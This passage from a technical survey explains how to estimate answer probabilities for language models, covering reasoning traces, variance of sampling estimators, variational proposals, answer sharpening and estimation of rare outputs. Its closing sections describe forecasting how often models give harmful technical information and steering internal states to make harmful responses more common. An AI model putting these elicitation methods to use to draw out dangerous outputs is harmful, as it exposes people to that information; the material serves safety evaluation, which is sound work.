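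The exact likelihood depends on both the network and the unmasking rule, so a different rule would give a different value. It can be above or below the ELBO, because the ELBO is a bound for a model that fills in tokens in random order. The exact value is more relevant to a user who generates text with the confidence rule.

*TUBE* (2026) keeps the random order and adds an upper bound on the log-likelihood, so the true value must lie between the ELBO and this upper bound. If the upper bound is below the exact log-likelihood of a left-to-right model, the left-to-right model has the higher likelihood. *TUBE* used this test on block models and found them still clearly behind standard left-to-right models, so the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood does not explain all of their disadvantage.

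## Language models that reason before answering

A left-to-right language model can report the exact log-likelihood of any text in one pass. But many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users mostly care about the answer. Many different reasoning texts can lead to the same answer, so its probability is a sum over a latent variable:

P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(a | x, z).

Here x is the question, a is the answer, and z is the reasoning text, or trace. The model can compute both factors for any one trace, but there are too many possible traces to sum the product over all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible traces that are only 100 tokens long.

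### Which probability is meant

A researcher can also ask the model to answer at once and read off the answer's probability in one pass, but that measures a different behaviour. A model might multiply two large numbers correctly with probability 0.05 if it has to answer immediately, and 0.9 if it can reason first. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for these two kinds of probability.

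The log-probability of one complete response, including its trace, is also a poor substitute for the answer's log-probability, because it is a valid lower bound but too loose to be useful. A trace of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.3 nats per token has a log-probability of −300, even if nearly every trace leads to the same answer and the answer's log-probability is therefore close to 0.

The answer's probability also depends on settings such as the limit on response length. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The average probability of a correct answer was 29 percent with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, 45 percent with 4,096 and 71 percent with 8,192.

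### Counting answers or averaging their probabilities

The simplest estimate of P(a | x), or p for short, is the fraction of M sampled runs that end in the answer a. Alternatively, the researcher can sample M traces, append a to each one, and average the probabilities the model gives it:

p̂ = (1/M) Σ P(a | x, z_j).

Both estimates are unbiased. To compare their variances, write s for P(a | x, z), which differs from trace to trace and averages p. The variance of counting, per run, splits into two parts:

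p(1 − p) = Var(s) + average of s(1 − s).

Var(s) comes from differences between traces, and the rest of the variance comes from sampling an answer once the trace is fixed. Averaging probabilities leaves only Var(s), so its variance is never higher than that of sampling answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for the gradients used in training.

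The gain disappears if the trace already settles the answer, since s is then always zero or one. The table shows three ways to reach p = 0.02:

| How traces lead to the answer | Variance per run, counting | Variance per run, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Half give it 4%, the rest 0% | 0.0196 | 0.0004 |
| 2% give it 95%, the rest 0.1% | 0.0196 | 0.0177 |
| 2% give it 100%, the rest 0% | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |

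A reasoning trace for a mathematics problem usually states the result before the final answer begins, so the last two rows are probably closer to what happens in practice than the first.

With p = 0.02, the chance that all 64 runs miss the answer is 0.98⁶⁴, or 27 percent, and counting then gives an estimated log-probability of minus infinity. In the middle row, averaging gives a finite estimate, but not a better one. When none of the 64 traces is among the favourable 2 percent, the estimate is log 0.001, or −6.9 nats, while the true value is −3.9. The error can't be detected from the sample because all 64 probabilities agree.

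Estimating the log-probability of one such answer by counting takes about 4,900 runs for a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. Estimating the total over 500 such questions with a standard deviation of 1 nat takes 24,500 runs per question, or about 12 million in all. If each run writes 5,000 tokens, that is about 61 billion tokens.

The same difficulty affects training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the series for log p that underlies IBS. Standard reinforcement learning maximises p, which amounts to keeping only the first term. The paper's method averages the gradient over only the successful runs, which keeps the first N terms when there are N runs. With 64 runs, those terms give −3.78 nats for p = 0.02, close to the true −3.91. For p = 0.001 they give −4.68 instead of −6.91, so the hardest questions still get too little weight.

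### Answers with more than one correct form

Averaging requires an exact answer string. If the reference answer is 8/5 but the model usually writes 1.6, the average leaves out most of the probability that the model answers correctly. A program that counts correct answers, however, can accept both forms.

A researcher could list the accepted forms of the answer, pick one at random, and multiply its probability by the number of forms. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be noisier than counting correct answers. If there are 10 forms and a given trace leads to a correct answer half the time, the worst-case variance is 2.25, against 0.25 for counting. Adding up the probabilities of all 10 forms would avoid the noise, but the full list is often unknown or infinite.

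The point where the answer joins the trace also needs care, because the model may split the same characters into different tokens depending on what follows them. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* therefore ends the trace just before the last character of the opening answer tag.

Lower variance did not clearly improve the trained models. On a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 33.3 percent to 46.9 percent when it was trained on averaged probabilities, and to 47.0 percent when it was trained with a separate model that checked its answers. The practical advantage of averaging was needing no checker.

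### When the provider returns only text

A researcher without access to probabilities can still estimate the log-likelihood by counting sampled answers, either adding a half to the counts of hits and misses or using IBS. At p = 0.02, IBS takes 50 runs on average, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 1.24 nats. If 64 runs produce no hits, the researcher can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.046.

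Some of the benefit of averaging is available if the provider lets users supply a trace and have the model continue from it. The researcher can then sample several answers after each trace, which takes little computation because answers are short. With k answers per trace, the variance per trace is

Var(s) + [average of s(1 − s)]/k.

Drawing ten answers per trace reduces the variance from 0.0196 to 0.0023 in the first row of the table but does not change it in the last row.

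### Drawing traces with the answer in view

If only 2 percent of traces lead to the answer, it would help to draw more of them. *RAVR* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to show which traces to favour:

P(z | x, a) = P(a | x, z) P(z | x)/P(a | x).

This is the posterior, which weights each trace in proportion to how probable it makes the answer. Nobody can sample from it directly, but a model that sees both the question and the answer can approximate it. *Variational Reasoning* trains such a model as a proposal and reweights its traces, which gives a k-draw bound on log P(a | x) of the same kind as for image generators.

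The length of the traces makes the weights very unstable. Suppose the proposal differs from the posterior by only 0.01 nats per token. Over 5,000 tokens the difference adds up to 50 nats, and by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule an accurate estimate would need about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, traces. To make training workable, Zhou and colleagues take the nth root of each trace's probability ratio, where n is the number of tokens in the trace. A ratio of e^(−50) then becomes 0.99. This stabilizes the weights, but their average no longer estimates the answer's probability, so the method is useful for training but not for measuring a log-likelihood.

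A proposal can also copy the answer into the trace without deriving it. The researchers saw this as a risk of maximising the ELBO, so they trained the proposal on traces that the reasoning model had written without seeing the answer, weighting each trace by how often it led to a correct answer. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that penalising a proposal for straying from the model's usual traces does not make it cover all of them. If the proposal misses a common way of reaching the answer, the bound will be too low.

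The experiments used 16,710 mathematics and programming problems, with eight proposed responses for each. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 21.4% |
| Ordinary training on the supplied traces | 51.4% |
| Variational method, proposal without the answer | 48.2% |
| Variational method, proposal with the answer | 55.7% |

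The whole improvement over ordinary training comes from conditioning the proposal on the answer. The gain shrank to 1.7 points for a model with 32 billion parameters. These scores measure accuracy, though, and a model can become more accurate even if the bound is not close to the log-likelihood.

### Sharpening the answer's probability

Arzhantsev and colleagues use the sum over traces to choose better answers. Their method, marginal sharpening, is designed to sample each answer with probability proportional to P(a | x)^K. If three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting K = 4 changes them to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. This helps when the correct answer is already the most probable and hurts when it isn't.

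A whole-number power is easier to estimate than a logarithm, because it is a polynomial. With K independent traces, the product

P(a | x, z₁) × … × P(a | x, z_K)

is an unbiased estimate of P(a | x)^K. The method samples K traces and then writes a single answer token by token, favouring tokens that are probable after all of them. It can also average over S such groups. Choosing one token at a time is an approximation, because it ignores how each choice affects the rest of the answer.

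The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B. Apart from the single response, every method used 32 traces:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Short programs (HumanEval+) | Contest programs (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 84.5% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Most common answer | 93.2% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Sharpening, K = 32, S = 1 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 34.3% |
| Sharpening, K = 4, S = 8 | 92.8% | 86.0% | 34.9% |

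Voting works best in mathematics, where a program can check whether two answers are equivalent. It does little for code, because two correct programs are rarely identical. However, the differences are small. The 2.4-point lead over voting on HumanEval+ amounts to four of its 164 problems.

An earlier method, power sampling, sharpens the probability of the whole response, so traces that reach the same answer compete with each other. With the 4-billion-parameter model, power sampling took 115 minutes per HumanEval+ problem and was slightly less accurate than marginal sharpening, which took 3 minutes.

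### Outputs too rare to sample

Some outputs matter even at a probability of one in a billion, because a widely used model answers billions of queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests estimation methods on three small models that do not reason. The models always choose the highest-scoring next token, so the randomness comes from the input, a string of random tokens. The task is to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token when the true probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce the token even once in most cases.

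Two of the methods use importance sampling. They sample more of the inputs that raise the target token's score, then reweight the results to correct for this. One adjusts each input position separately, and the other samples whole inputs with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the network's final internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into 4 billion artificial ones. QLD is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

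The table gives the root mean squared error for the largest model, calculated from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report:

| Method | Error in log-probability (nats) | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.6 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 2.5 | 12 |
| QLD | 2.2 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 2.0 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.7 | 5 |

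Even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of five. These figures also make the methods look more accurate than they are, because the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. They needed an adjustment of this kind because many estimates were zero. The values treated as true came from 4.3 billion samples. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that many samples, so the values for the rarest tokens are uncertain by about half.

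Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without the fitted curve, using an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They added a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them at random, and repeats. If a tenth survive each round, nine rounds reach a probability of one in a billion. The internal states come from a fitted distribution, so any error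 in the fit carries over to the estimate.

The best method depended on which errors mattered more. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, QLD won because it usually overestimates. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer that bias, but a researcher comparing log-likelihoods would not.

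### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how bad the worst of n future queries will be, given a test on far fewer. For each test query they compute the probability p of a specified harmful output. They take the ten highest values and extrapolate, assuming that the highest probability p_n among n queries follows

−log p_n = C n^(−c),

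with C and c fitted to the data. If the highest log-probability is about −8 among 100 queries and −6 among 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 is −3.4. The probability has then risen from 0.03 percent to 3.4 percent.

They tested this on requests for dangerous technical information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. Because 72 percent of forecasts were within one power of ten, a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

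In these tests, the researchers could compute the probability of a fixed sentence in one pass. To count any response containing the key information, they had to sample 100 responses per query, and sometimes 500, which comes to at least a million responses for 10,000 queries. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, and were right 75 percent of the time about when the highest probability would exceed one half.

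As in a parameter search, the highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high. If 1,000 queries all had a true probability of 1 percent and each was estimated from 100 responses, the ten highest estimates would average more than 4 percent. Jones and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping unpromising queries early or using importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 importance sampling method by Angell and colleagues, which alters a model's internal states to make harmful responses more common, then reweights those responses to estimate their probability under the original model.

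The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. People who rephrase a request each time the model refuses would break that assumption, and more samples from the original queries would not reveal the error.
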